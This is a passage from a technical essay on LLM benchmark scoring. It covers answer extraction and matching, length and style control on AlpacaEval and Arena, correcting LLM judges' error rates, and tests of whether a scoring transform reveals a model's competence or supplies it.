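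Their other evidence is better. They read 300 replies for which the old and new methods disagreed, and the regenerated answer matched the conclusion of the model's reasoning far more often. They also had other models do the regenerating:

| Model that states the final answer | Reasoning by Qwen3-32B | Reasoning by R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the reasoning | 87.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.3 | 68.9 |
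| Gemma-3-1B | 86.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.4 | 72.5 |

A model as small as Qwen3-0.6B could hardly score 86% on MMLU by itself, so nearly all of those answers must have been in Qwen3-32B's text. This is strong evidence of latent competence. But when Qwen3-8B extracted the answers from R1-Llama-8B's reasoning, the score was 3.7 points higher than when R1-Llama-8B extracted them itself. Qwen3-8B is the better model and probably corrected some of the answers. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for reasoning and extraction, which removes this problem.

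Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the replies reached the 4,096-token limit before the model had finished reasoning. Answer Regeneration produces an answer for these too, but some of those answers may be fresh guesses, since Qwen3-32B gets 78.4% on MMLU without any reasoning. These answers still reflect the model's own ability, but the regenerated score measures a system that makes a second call, and a user who received only the unfinished reply would have had no answer.

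### Matching against a reference answer

Another approach skips the separate extraction step. In answer matching, a language model receives the question, the whole reply and the reference answer, and decides whether the reply agrees with the reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested this on hard problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, where a rule-based checker could supply the true verdicts. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

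$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If both graders mark half of the replies right, $P_e$ is 0.5, so a π of 0.97 means they agree on 98.5% of replies and a π of 0.72 means they agree on 86%.

| Way of grading Qwen2.5-7B | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference answer | 0.97 |
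| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the same problems | 0.26 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model that had the reference answer graded more accurately than a 671-billion-parameter model that didn't. Comparing two answers is much easier than working out whether an answer is right. The figure for multiple choice is low for a different reason, which is that choosing an option is a different task from producing an answer. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but did not give the right answer when it had to write one.

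Matching also worked on questions with answers in ordinary language. On selected questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two harder multiple-choice benchmarks, even Qwen3-4B agreed with a human grader nearly as well as a second human did. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a still smaller model, with 210 million parameters, on about a million graded examples. It graded MATH answers correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for pattern extraction. Without such training, small models can be useless as matchers. Qwen3-0.6B graded only 50.2% of MMLU replies correctly.

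Answer matching needs questions with a single right answer. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from existing multiple-choice questions, fewer than half were still specific enough, and those leaned toward science and mathematics. A matcher might also accept answers it should reject. An extractor has to output one answer before it is compared with the key, but a matcher is given the key along with the reply. If the key is 9, the matcher might accept "either 2 or 9", and the model would get credit without having chosen between them. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could exploit this with vague or multiple answers. Instructing the matcher to reject any reply that doesn't give a single final answer would help, but evaluators should test the instruction on such replies.

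### How close an answer has to be

Some answers have no single correct wording, so the evaluator must also decide how much difference to accept. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, had five models extract facts from 52 research articles and scored the results at three levels of strictness. Strict scoring accepts only exact matches in meaning, medium scoring also accepts answers with extra detail, and lenient scoring also accepts answers that leave detail out. A language model made these comparisons, and its verdicts matched those of human graders in 85% of the cases where two graders had agreed.

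The table shows average F1 scores, which combine the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. For the final answers, it shows the percentage that were exactly right.

| Task | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population linked to its sample size, location or both | 20.7 | 42.7 | 71.3 |
| Variables linked to units, methods or results | 35.8 | 42.5 | 47.2 |
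| Final answers about study descriptions, such as an average sample size | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Final answers about methods and variables | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The rise from 20.7 to 71.3 has two parts that should be treated differently. The first 22 points come from answers that contained the right information and something extra, so they reflect latent competence. The other 28.6 points come from answers that left something out, and crediting those lowers the standard without revealing any hidden ability. If an article studied children aged 5 to 18 and the model wrote "children", lenient scoring gives full credit. Somebody sorting articles by topic might not mind the missing ages, but a researcher comparing age groups would have to go back to the article.

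The rows for final answers are flat because Tan and colleagues required those answers to match exactly at every level. The scores are still informative, because a single missing or duplicated item can make the final count wrong even when a model has found most of the evidence.

### Replies with no readable answer

When the extractor finds no answer, the evaluator can mark the reply wrong, leave it out of the average or try a better extractor. Wang and colleagues, who compared chat websites with APIs, left out replies with no readable answer, including refusals. This made almost no difference to their results, since they excluded only 71 of 102,048 replies. But Berriche and colleagues found that one model gave two readable replies in 1,000 on a cybersecurity test. Both were correct, so the model's accuracy is 100% if the evaluator leaves out the unreadable replies and 0.2% if the evaluator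 marks them wrong.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, which introduces the BenchHub collection of benchmarks, reports that an improved extractor failed far less often. The prompts asked models to put the final answer in a `\boxed{}` command. Almost all of Gemma-3-4B-It's Korean replies lacked the box, but many contained an answer. After the researchers added rules for common Korean phrasings, such as the equivalent of "the correct answer is B", the model's extraction failure rate fell from 97.99% to 1.14%. For OLMo-3-7B, it fell from 66.77% to 14.81%.

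(The paper is inconsistent on this point. A separate breakdown of the Korean replies has 43.4% of Gemma's and 46.9% of OLMo-3-7B's with neither a box nor a recognized phrase.)

The researchers also read 160 of the replies that still failed and found a valid answer in only two. The rest gave no answer, repeated the options or went off topic, so marking them wrong was reasonable. The rankings barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the old and new orders. With 15 models, that is about the correlation you get if one model moves two places and two others move one place each. Most of the change came from Gemma-3-4B-It. Bad extraction can therefore ruin one model's score while barely changing the overall ranking, so a high correlation doesn't assure someone who wants to use that model that its score is accurate.

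### Repairs in other kinds of test

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For the strict score, the program checks the reply as written. For the loose score, a reply also passes if it follows the instruction after the program removes the asterisks used for bold and italics, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these.

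Suppose a model is told to put its whole reply in quotation marks, and it starts with "Sure, here it is:" on a separate line. The reply fails the strict check and passes the loose one, which is fair if the user will copy only the quoted part. But if the model is told to write fewer than 100 words and writes 105, removing the last line could also turn a failure into a pass, even though the user received all 105 words.

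Code tests have a similar repair. BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks that use more than 100 Python libraries, and, as *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) explains, it runs a set of tests on each program to compute Pass@1, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. The prompt includes the opening lines of the program, which import the libraries. Chat models sometimes write a correct function but don't repeat those lines, and the program crashes. The benchmark's calibrated Pass@1 puts the missing lines back before running the tests. (The name has nothing to do with probabilities.)

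Adding the missing imports supplies very little competence, because those lines were already in the prompt. It would supply much more if the model had been responsible for choosing the libraries. A programmer who pastes the function into a file that already has the imports won't notice the omission, but any software that runs the reply as a complete program will crash.

The best-known repair of this kind was to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes asked why the instruction-tuned version of a model did so much worse at mathematics than the pretrained version. Another user who had looked at the raw replies reported that the answers were correct but counted as invalid. The maintainers replied that these models did not follow the format of the solved examples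 in the prompt, and that instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models had the same problem.

In February 2025, Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* announced that the company had regraded all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard using Math-Verify, a new parser for mathematical answers. But even a good parser can't help if an earlier step fails to find the answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used Math-Verify to compare mathematical answers, and Llama-3 70B still lost 29 points because their search for "Final answer:" had failed before the comparison.

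### Whether the format is part of the skill

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability but argue that it should not affect scores for knowledge, mathematics or reading comprehension. If a mathematics benchmark gives "so she has 18 rolls" a zero because of its format, the score will mislead anyone who wants to know whether the model can do arithmetic.

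The argument for counting format errors is that the model didn't provide the format the prompt asked for. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts failed extractions as errors for this reason, and somebody building a Korean product would want to know how often they happen. The argument is weaker when the prompt never states the format. The leaderboard's models had to infer it from solved examples, and a model that answers in its own style has not clearly disobeyed an instruction.

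Which argument applies depends on whether a person or a program reads the output, and Tan and colleagues' study shows how much this can matter. When the models read one article at a time, Gemma 4 always returned correctly structured data, while Qwen3.5-122B failed to do so in 41.5% of cases. Tan and colleagues repaired the data before scoring. On the tasks that link a population to its sample size or location, Qwen3.5-122B then scored 53.0 and Gemma 4 scored 38.9 at medium strictness. If the badly structured outputs had scored zero and were spread evenly over the tasks, Qwen3.5-122B would have scored about 31, below Gemma 4.

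A person reading the outputs should prefer Qwen3.5-122B. A program that accepts only the requested structure would work better with Gemma 4. But all of Qwen3.5-122B's failures were the same small mistake, a wrong label at the top of the data, such as "result" where the prompt had asked for "answers". A developer who noticed this could fix it with a line of code and would then do better with Qwen3.5-122B. So when a program reads the outputs, the relevant score is the one the model gets with the parser the developer will use.

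## Correcting for the grader's errors and biases

Many requests, such as one for a cover letter, have no single right answer, so evaluators can't score the replies by matching them to an answer key. Instead, they ask people or an LLM judge which of two replies is better, or whether a reply is acceptable. These verdicts contain errors, which an evaluator can try to correct before computing the score.

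Correcting the grader's errors is usually easier to defend than correcting the model's outputs. If a judge wrongly rejects one good reply in ten, users still receive those good replies, so removing the error brings the score closer to what users get. Lowering Model A's 95% forecasts to 70% before scoring them does the opposite, unless users can apply the same correction. The case for correcting the grader is strongest when its error is unrelated to the reply, as when a judge favors whichever reply it reads first. The case is weaker when the grader reacts to something the model did, such as writing at length.

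### Length control in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions. An LLM judge compares each reply with one from a baseline model and outputs the probability that the tested model's reply is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the win rate depended on the length of the replies. Telling the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary replies from 50% to 64.3%. Telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

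Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh(\Delta L / s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds into a probability, m is the tested model and b the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between the two replies, s is its standard deviation, and γ represents the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts only slightly more than a large one. After fitting, the evaluator sets the length term to zero, keeps the other two and averages the predictions. The result estimates how often the model would win if both replies always had the same length. If the model and instruction terms add to −0.5 and the length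 term is 0.8, the predicted chance of winning is 57% with the length term and 38% without it.

| Win rate (%) | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

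Rankings changed a lot. The score of an older GPT-4, whose replies were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and the model gained 20 places. The score of a fine-tuned Mistral model, whose replies were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and the model dropped eight places.

Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it suggests that the judge favored long replies more than the voters did. The voters may like long replies too, in which case removing the judge's whole preference for length could have lowered the correlation.

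Length control can also make a model look more capable than it is. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's replies to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to short length. Penalizing large length coefficients lowered the figure to 12.2%, which still credits the model with good replies that nobody would have received. Less extreme manipulation also works. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one small model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length instruction.

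### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that A beats B with probability σ(β_A − β_B). In August 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, added terms for style:

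$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z)$$

The vector z contains the differences between two replies in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each difference is divided by the two replies' total, (A − B)/(A + B), and then normalized. Before normalization, a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between replies of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between replies of 20 and 40 tokens. The style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by β alone, as if the two replies in each battle had the same style.

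Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. A one-unit advantage in normalized length therefore raises a 50% chance of winning to 56%.

| Rank in August 2024 | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

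Claude 3 Opus can rank 8th, 10th or 14th depending on which features of a reply the evaluator controls for. When the regression leaves out length, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because replies with lists are often long. Tone matters too, as very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In April 2025 Arena began controlling for emoji and tone as well, and Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell while Claude 3.7 rose.

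Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. It made the uncontrolled version the default for search in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of battle, which interrupts an ordinary chat. It found that voters favored the reply on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier turns. It added a regression term to correct for each bias. The correction for position is easier to justify than one for length, since a model doesn't determine which side its reply appears on.

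Small corrections can matter because the leading models are close. On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and the model in 15th place had 1,493. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a model with a 34-point lead wins 55% of battles. The length coefficient from 2024 equals 43 points. If length still matters about that much, a model whose replies were consistently one normalized unit longer could gain more than the gap between first and 15th place.

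### When length is part of the quality

Longer replies may win because they are better. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. A regression on votes can't fully separate the effect of length from that of quality, so it may attribute the benefit of useful explanation to length and lower the rating of a model that explains well.

The AlpacaEval results don't settle this. If length control removed exactly the judge's bias and the instructions changed nothing but length, each model's controlled win rate would be the same for all three instructions. Mixtral's was nearly the same, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points between concise and detailed replies, either because the detail was useful or because some length bias remained. GPT-4 lost 8 points when it was concise and gained less than 2 when it was detailed, as one would expect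 if cutting removed useful content and padding added little. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials, which would be better evidence than more regressions on existing votes.

Publishing both figures answers much of the objection, and it takes little extra work because both come from the same votes. The uncontrolled ranking is more useful to someone who will read the replies in a chat window and has tastes like the voters'. The controlled one is more relevant to a developer whose product limits length and strips formatting. But it is still a prediction about replies the models didn't write, so it would be better to test the models under the product's actual limits.

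*Style Outweighs Substance* gives another reason not to publish only the uncontrolled figure when the judge is an LLM. It found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### A judge with known error rates

Sometimes the judge gives a yes/no verdict, such as whether a reply contains a factual error. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound replies that it leaves alone. The flagged replies are a mixture of correct and false alarms:

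$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate})(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the judge flags 20% of replies as faulty, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected estimate of the fault rate is (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or 14.3%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 143 are faulty, and the judge flags 114 of them along with 86 of the 857 sound replies. If specificity is only 0.8, the estimate is zero, because the judge would flag 20% of replies even if none were faulty. If specificity is 0.95, the estimate is 20%. Sensitivity matters much less here, since changing it to 0.7 or 0.9 while specificity stays at 0.9 gives 16.7% or 12.5%.

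The evaluator therefore needs human labels on many sound replies. If people label 100 replies as sound and the judge passes 90 of them, the 95% interval for specificity is roughly 84% to 96%, and the estimated share of faulty replies could be anywhere from 6% to 21%. Running the judge on more replies doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Estimating the share to within two percentage points would take about 1,300 labelled sound replies, even if sensitivity were known exactly.

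Weak judges make the problem worse. Writing π for the true rate and SE for a standard error, the usual approximation is

$$\text{SE}(\pi)^2 \approx \frac{\text{SE}(\text{flagged})^2 + (1-\pi)^2\,\text{SE}(\text{specificity})^2 + \pi^2\,\text{SE}(\text{sensitivity})^2}{(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)^2}$$

For a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the denominator is 0.2², so errors in the flagged rate grow fivefold. For a judge that guesses at random, the denominator is zero, so no amount of data can correct its results.

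Another way to use the labels is prediction-powered inference, which starts from the judge's average and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled replies. Say the judge flags 20% of 2,000 replies. On another 200 from the same model, chosen at random, it flags 40 and people find 29 faulty. The estimate is 20% − 5.5% = 14.5%. The evaluator can also give the judge's verdicts less weight in both parts of the calculation. With the error rates from the example above, the margins are:

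| Method | Approximate 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.9 |
| Error-rate formula, with both rates estimated from the 200 | ±6.7 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight on the judge | ±4.9 |
| Prediction-powered, half weight on the judge | ±3.9 |

The error-rate formula does worse than ignoring the judge, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and not as direct evidence about the model. It is more useful when the evaluator can reuse labels from other models' replies. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) notes that prediction-powered inference is hard to scale because it needs labels for each new model and benchmark.

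Reusing labels across models requires the judge to have the same error rates on every model, an assumption that Vossler and colleagues call strong constancy. A judge that favors its own replies breaks this assumption. If a judge flags 20% of the replies from each of two models, but its specificity is 0.9 on the first and 0.8 on the second, the true rates are 14.3% for the first and zero for the second.

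### What judges alone can establish

Vossler and colleagues also asked what an evaluator with unlimited data but no human labels could learn from judges. For right/wrong verdicts, the evaluator can recover the models' ranking, but not their true scores, if the judge has constant error rates and is more likely to pass right answers than wrong ones. If a judge passes 70% of one model's answers and 60% of another's, the first model is better, but its accuracy could be 70% with a perfect judge or 86% with one that passes 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. When judges may favor their own answers, recovering the ranking requires at least two judges and four models.

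With three or more score levels, even the ranking can be unrecoverable. For example, suppose a judge gives these scores:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average if the judge is perfect | Average if half of true 3s get a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| Model Y | 25% | 45% | 30% | 2.05 | 2.35 |

Both accounts of the judge fit the data perfectly, but they rank the models in opposite orders. More verdicts from this judge would not show which account is right, but having people check a sample of the 2s could. Without such labels, Vossler and colleagues recommend Bayesian inference, which requires the evaluator to state assumptions about the judge's errors and vary those assumptions. In some tests, the stated intervals contained the true value 30% more often with this method.

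### Calibrated win probabilities

Changing the judge can shift a model's score by far more than the published margin of error, which accounts for chance but not for the choice of judge. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports that on Arena-Hard, another benchmark that uses an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 has a win rate of 79.0% ± 2 with one judge and 49.1% ± 2.5 with another. Its rank falls from second to eighth.

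Kargi and Salinas tried to make judges' verdicts produce the ratings that human votes would give. Their judges score both replies from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both orders, and average the differences into one number, s. The usual method records a win whenever s is positive, so 9 against 8 counts as much as 8 against 2. They instead record a win probability of σ(βs), with β fitted to human votes on battles between other models, so they need no human votes on the model being rated. With β = 0.5, a difference of 1 becomes 62% and a difference of 4 becomes 88%. This is temperature scaling with T = 2, applied to the judge instead of the model.

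They tested this with eight judges and 55 models from Chatbot Arena. The average error in the ratings fell from 45.9 Elo points to 17.9, but the rank correlation with the human leaderboard changed by no more than 0.012 for any judge. As with Model A's forecasts, the order was already good but the scale was too extreme, with strong models rated too high and weak ones too low. The correction is therefore useful mainly for estimating how often one model would beat another.

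Kargi and Salinas used conformal prediction to put an interval around each new rating, with the width set from the errors on models that already have human ratings. Calibrated probabilities cut the median width of the 90% intervals by 39% to 70%. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, the median fell from 261 points to 78. Even the best judge's intervals were about 74 points wide, more than twice the gap between first and 15th place on Arena's text leaderboard. The intervals are reliable only if new models resemble those with human ratings, and calibration does not remove a judge's preference for models from its own family.

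## How to tell whether a transform reveals competence or adds it

A transform can raise a model's score because the output reflected ability that the scoring had missed, or because the evaluator supplied something the model lacked. The gain looks the same in both cases, so telling the two apart takes further evidence.

### Hidden ability and generous evaluators

Psychologists who study infants and animals have the same problem. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies who drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall. They might not understand gravity, or just have poor control of their hands. When babies watched a puppet show in which an object floated without support, they stared at it for longer, as if surprised. The easier test revealed knowledge that their ordinary behaviour had hidden.

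Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, make the same argument about AI. They use "task demand" to mean a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested, and predicted that task demands would hurt weak models most. They gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, a harder and an easier version of tests in four areas. One area was trick questions, such as what a coat costs if a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the harder version, the model had to write the price. In the easier one, it only had to assign a higher probability to the right answer, $1.50, than to the tempting wrong one, $3. The performance gap between the two versions tended to be smaller for larger models, and the trend was statistically significant in every area except the trick questions. The easier versions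 also showed ability earlier in one model's training.

But an evaluator who keeps making a test easier will eventually find a version that the model passes. A model that knows nothing about coats will still choose correctly between two prices half the time but almost never write the right one, so it would show a large gap between the versions without any hidden ability. Hu and Frank's grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% whether the evaluator uses the model's answers or its probabilities. Some models' answers scored close to 50%, so the generally higher scores from probabilities are much better evidence of hidden ability.

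Generous testing can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. As Firestone recounts, Nim learned some signs but never the grammar. This result was informative because removing the obstacle could have led to success and didn't. For the same reason, a transform is good evidence of competence only if it would have failed on a model without that competence. Five questions help to establish this:

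1. What information did the transform use, and would a user have it?
2. Did the evaluator fit it on other data?
3. What score does the same pipeline give a random or untrained model?
4. Did the evaluator choose the transform by looking at the test score?
5. Does the gain survive a different scorer?

### Would a user have the information?

Some transforms need only the model itself. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 early papers on Jev and similar models, describes a study that simulated a population's answers. Jev's probabilities were much better calibrated when the researchers asked for a separate probability for each option and rescaled them to sum to one than when they asked Jev to choose among the options. Any customer can get this improvement, because the method needs no labelled answers.

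If the transform needs labels, the evaluator should say how many it used and where they came from, so readers can judge whether they could do the same.

### Did the evaluator fit it on other data?

Experiments in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) show why this matters. Zhong and Andreas built small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and filled their middle layers with random numbers, which they never trained. In one version they trained only the readout, the last step, which turns the network's internal state into an answer. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 199.

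The network got 47.9% of the pairs used to fit the readout right, but only 0.4% of new pairs, where guessing gives about 0.5%. An evaluator who fitted and scored the readout on the same pairs would have concluded that a random network could do this arithmetic nearly half the time.

Even testing on new data doesn't always show where an ability came from. When Zhong and Andreas also trained the input encoding, which turns each number into a list of values for the network to process, accuracy on new pairs was 100%, even though the middle layers were still random. The trained parts had learned a rule that worked on new pairs.

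### What would a random model score?

#### Random labels for probes

Researchers who study language models' internal representations met this problem early. They use probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activations. If a probe is 97% accurate, the model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to identify them during its own training. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task if the activations preserve the input.

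Their solution is the control task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always have tag 17, whatever the sentence, and train the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Since the tags have nothing to do with language, the probe has to memorize them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for ELMo, an early language model, in percent.

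| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one can memorize nearly anything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also reverse a comparison. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

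A high score on a control task can partly reflect the model, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. If that were true, the probe should do equally well on any model's activations. But activations that make each word easy to recognize would help with random tags too.

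Newer control tasks test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing how early a state was. One control gave all the states at each position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes beat the shuffled control, so they were detecting more than position. Their average AUROC advantage over that control was 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

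#### Random networks

Zhong and Andreas' experiments provide a different baseline, with real tasks and a random model. These are the accuracies in percent when they trained different parts around the random middle layers:

| Task | Readout only | Input encoding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder, new pairs | 0.4 | 1.2 | 100 |
| Finding the value that goes with a marker | 17.7 | 100 | 100 |
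| Adding ten-digit numbers | 27.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 92.3 | 100 | 100 |

If an evaluator fits a readout to a trained model and gets 92% on the parentheses task, the score is no evidence that the model learned anything about parentheses. The same score on any of the other three tasks would be much stronger evidence of learning. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart without running the baseline.

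Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some abilities before training and only need the right encoding to use them. This is partly supported by evidence that the random layers contributed. Accuracy on addition with remainder fell from 100% to 1.3% when the network was 16 units wide instead of 1,024. But an evaluator who accepts this definition of ability must also accept that a network that has never seen a number can add. Someone choosing a model wants to know what it can do with inputs they are able to write. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make even an entirely random transformer reproduce a standard statistical method that predicts by averaging known examples, with more weight on similar ones. Because the weights are random, any information about the task must come from the prompt.

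#### A model that ignores the question

A simpler baseline is a model that ignores its input and gives every option the same probability. *JevBench* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, for instance whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. (A leaderboard for decision models, discussed below, has the same name but measures something else.) The uniform baseline scored 89.4 for consistency, higher than every real model, with an accuracy of only 39.8%. *JevBench* therefore recommends reading every consistency score alongside accuracy and the Brier score.

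The same check is useful for temperature scaling on OpenDecisions, since half of the Capability score measures calibration. A model that picks answers at random and claims to be 99% sure would have a Capability near zero. A fitted temperature would flatten its probabilities until all options were about equally likely. If the right answers were evenly spread, the calibration half of its score would rise to around 90 or more, and its Capability to roughly 45 to 50.

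Temperature scaling would thus add more than 40 points to the score of a random model, which has no hidden ability, compared with the 6.7 it added to Gemma 4 31B's. So the size of the gain doesn't measure hidden ability. Comparing Gemma's rescaled score of 79.6 with the random model's rescaled score is more informative, because both scores include the gain from scaling.

### Where reading a model ends and changing it begins

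Geuter and colleagues also trained parts of Gemma 4 31B, so we can compare increasingly deep interventions on one model. They first trained a new readout, called a head, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The head can give each number in the model's final internal state a separate weight for each answer letter. They then trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added throughout the model. These changed the internal state itself.

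| What the researchers fitted | Capability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9 |
| Three temperatures | 79.6 |
| New head, rest of the model fixed | 78.9 |
| Adapters, original head | 84.9 |
| Adapters and head (average of three runs) | 84.4 |

The new head was no better than three temperatures, despite a training pool of 417,825 questions. This suggests that the model's ordinary probabilities for the letters already contain most of the information a simple readout could get from its internal state. Tang and Zheng describe a similar result by Yu and Yao, who found that a specially trained head was no more accurate than the ordinary readout with the same model, data and training budget. A head may help a smaller model slightly. On seven other datasets, a head raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 76.8% to 78.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Full training raised accuracy to 85.0%.

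Adapters improved the ability half of Gemma's score, which no temperature can do. It rose from 71.9 to 76.8 in the first version the researchers released. The overall gain from adapters was 4.8 points, with a margin of error of 2.0. Without temperatures, the score rises by 9.0 points, from 72.9 to 81.9, but much of that gain comes from correcting the model's confidence, a correction that could have been made with three numbers.

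One reasonable distinction is between transforms that only read what the model computed for the question, such as temperatures and heads, and transforms that alter that computation, such as adapters. But this distinction doesn't measure how much the readout itself contributes. Hewitt and Liang's larger probe only reads ELMo's activations, yet it can memorize almost any set of tags. A reader therefore also needs to know how well the readout performs on a control task or a random model.

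Crossing the line doesn't mean that the evaluator supplied all the gain, either. Adapters might teach the model new skills or help it use skills it already had. When Geuter and colleagues applied the same training to the version of Gemma without instruction tuning, that version reached only 70.3, which is lower than the instruction-tuned version's score with temperatures alone. Most of the trained model's performance must therefore come from what Gemma had learned before this training.

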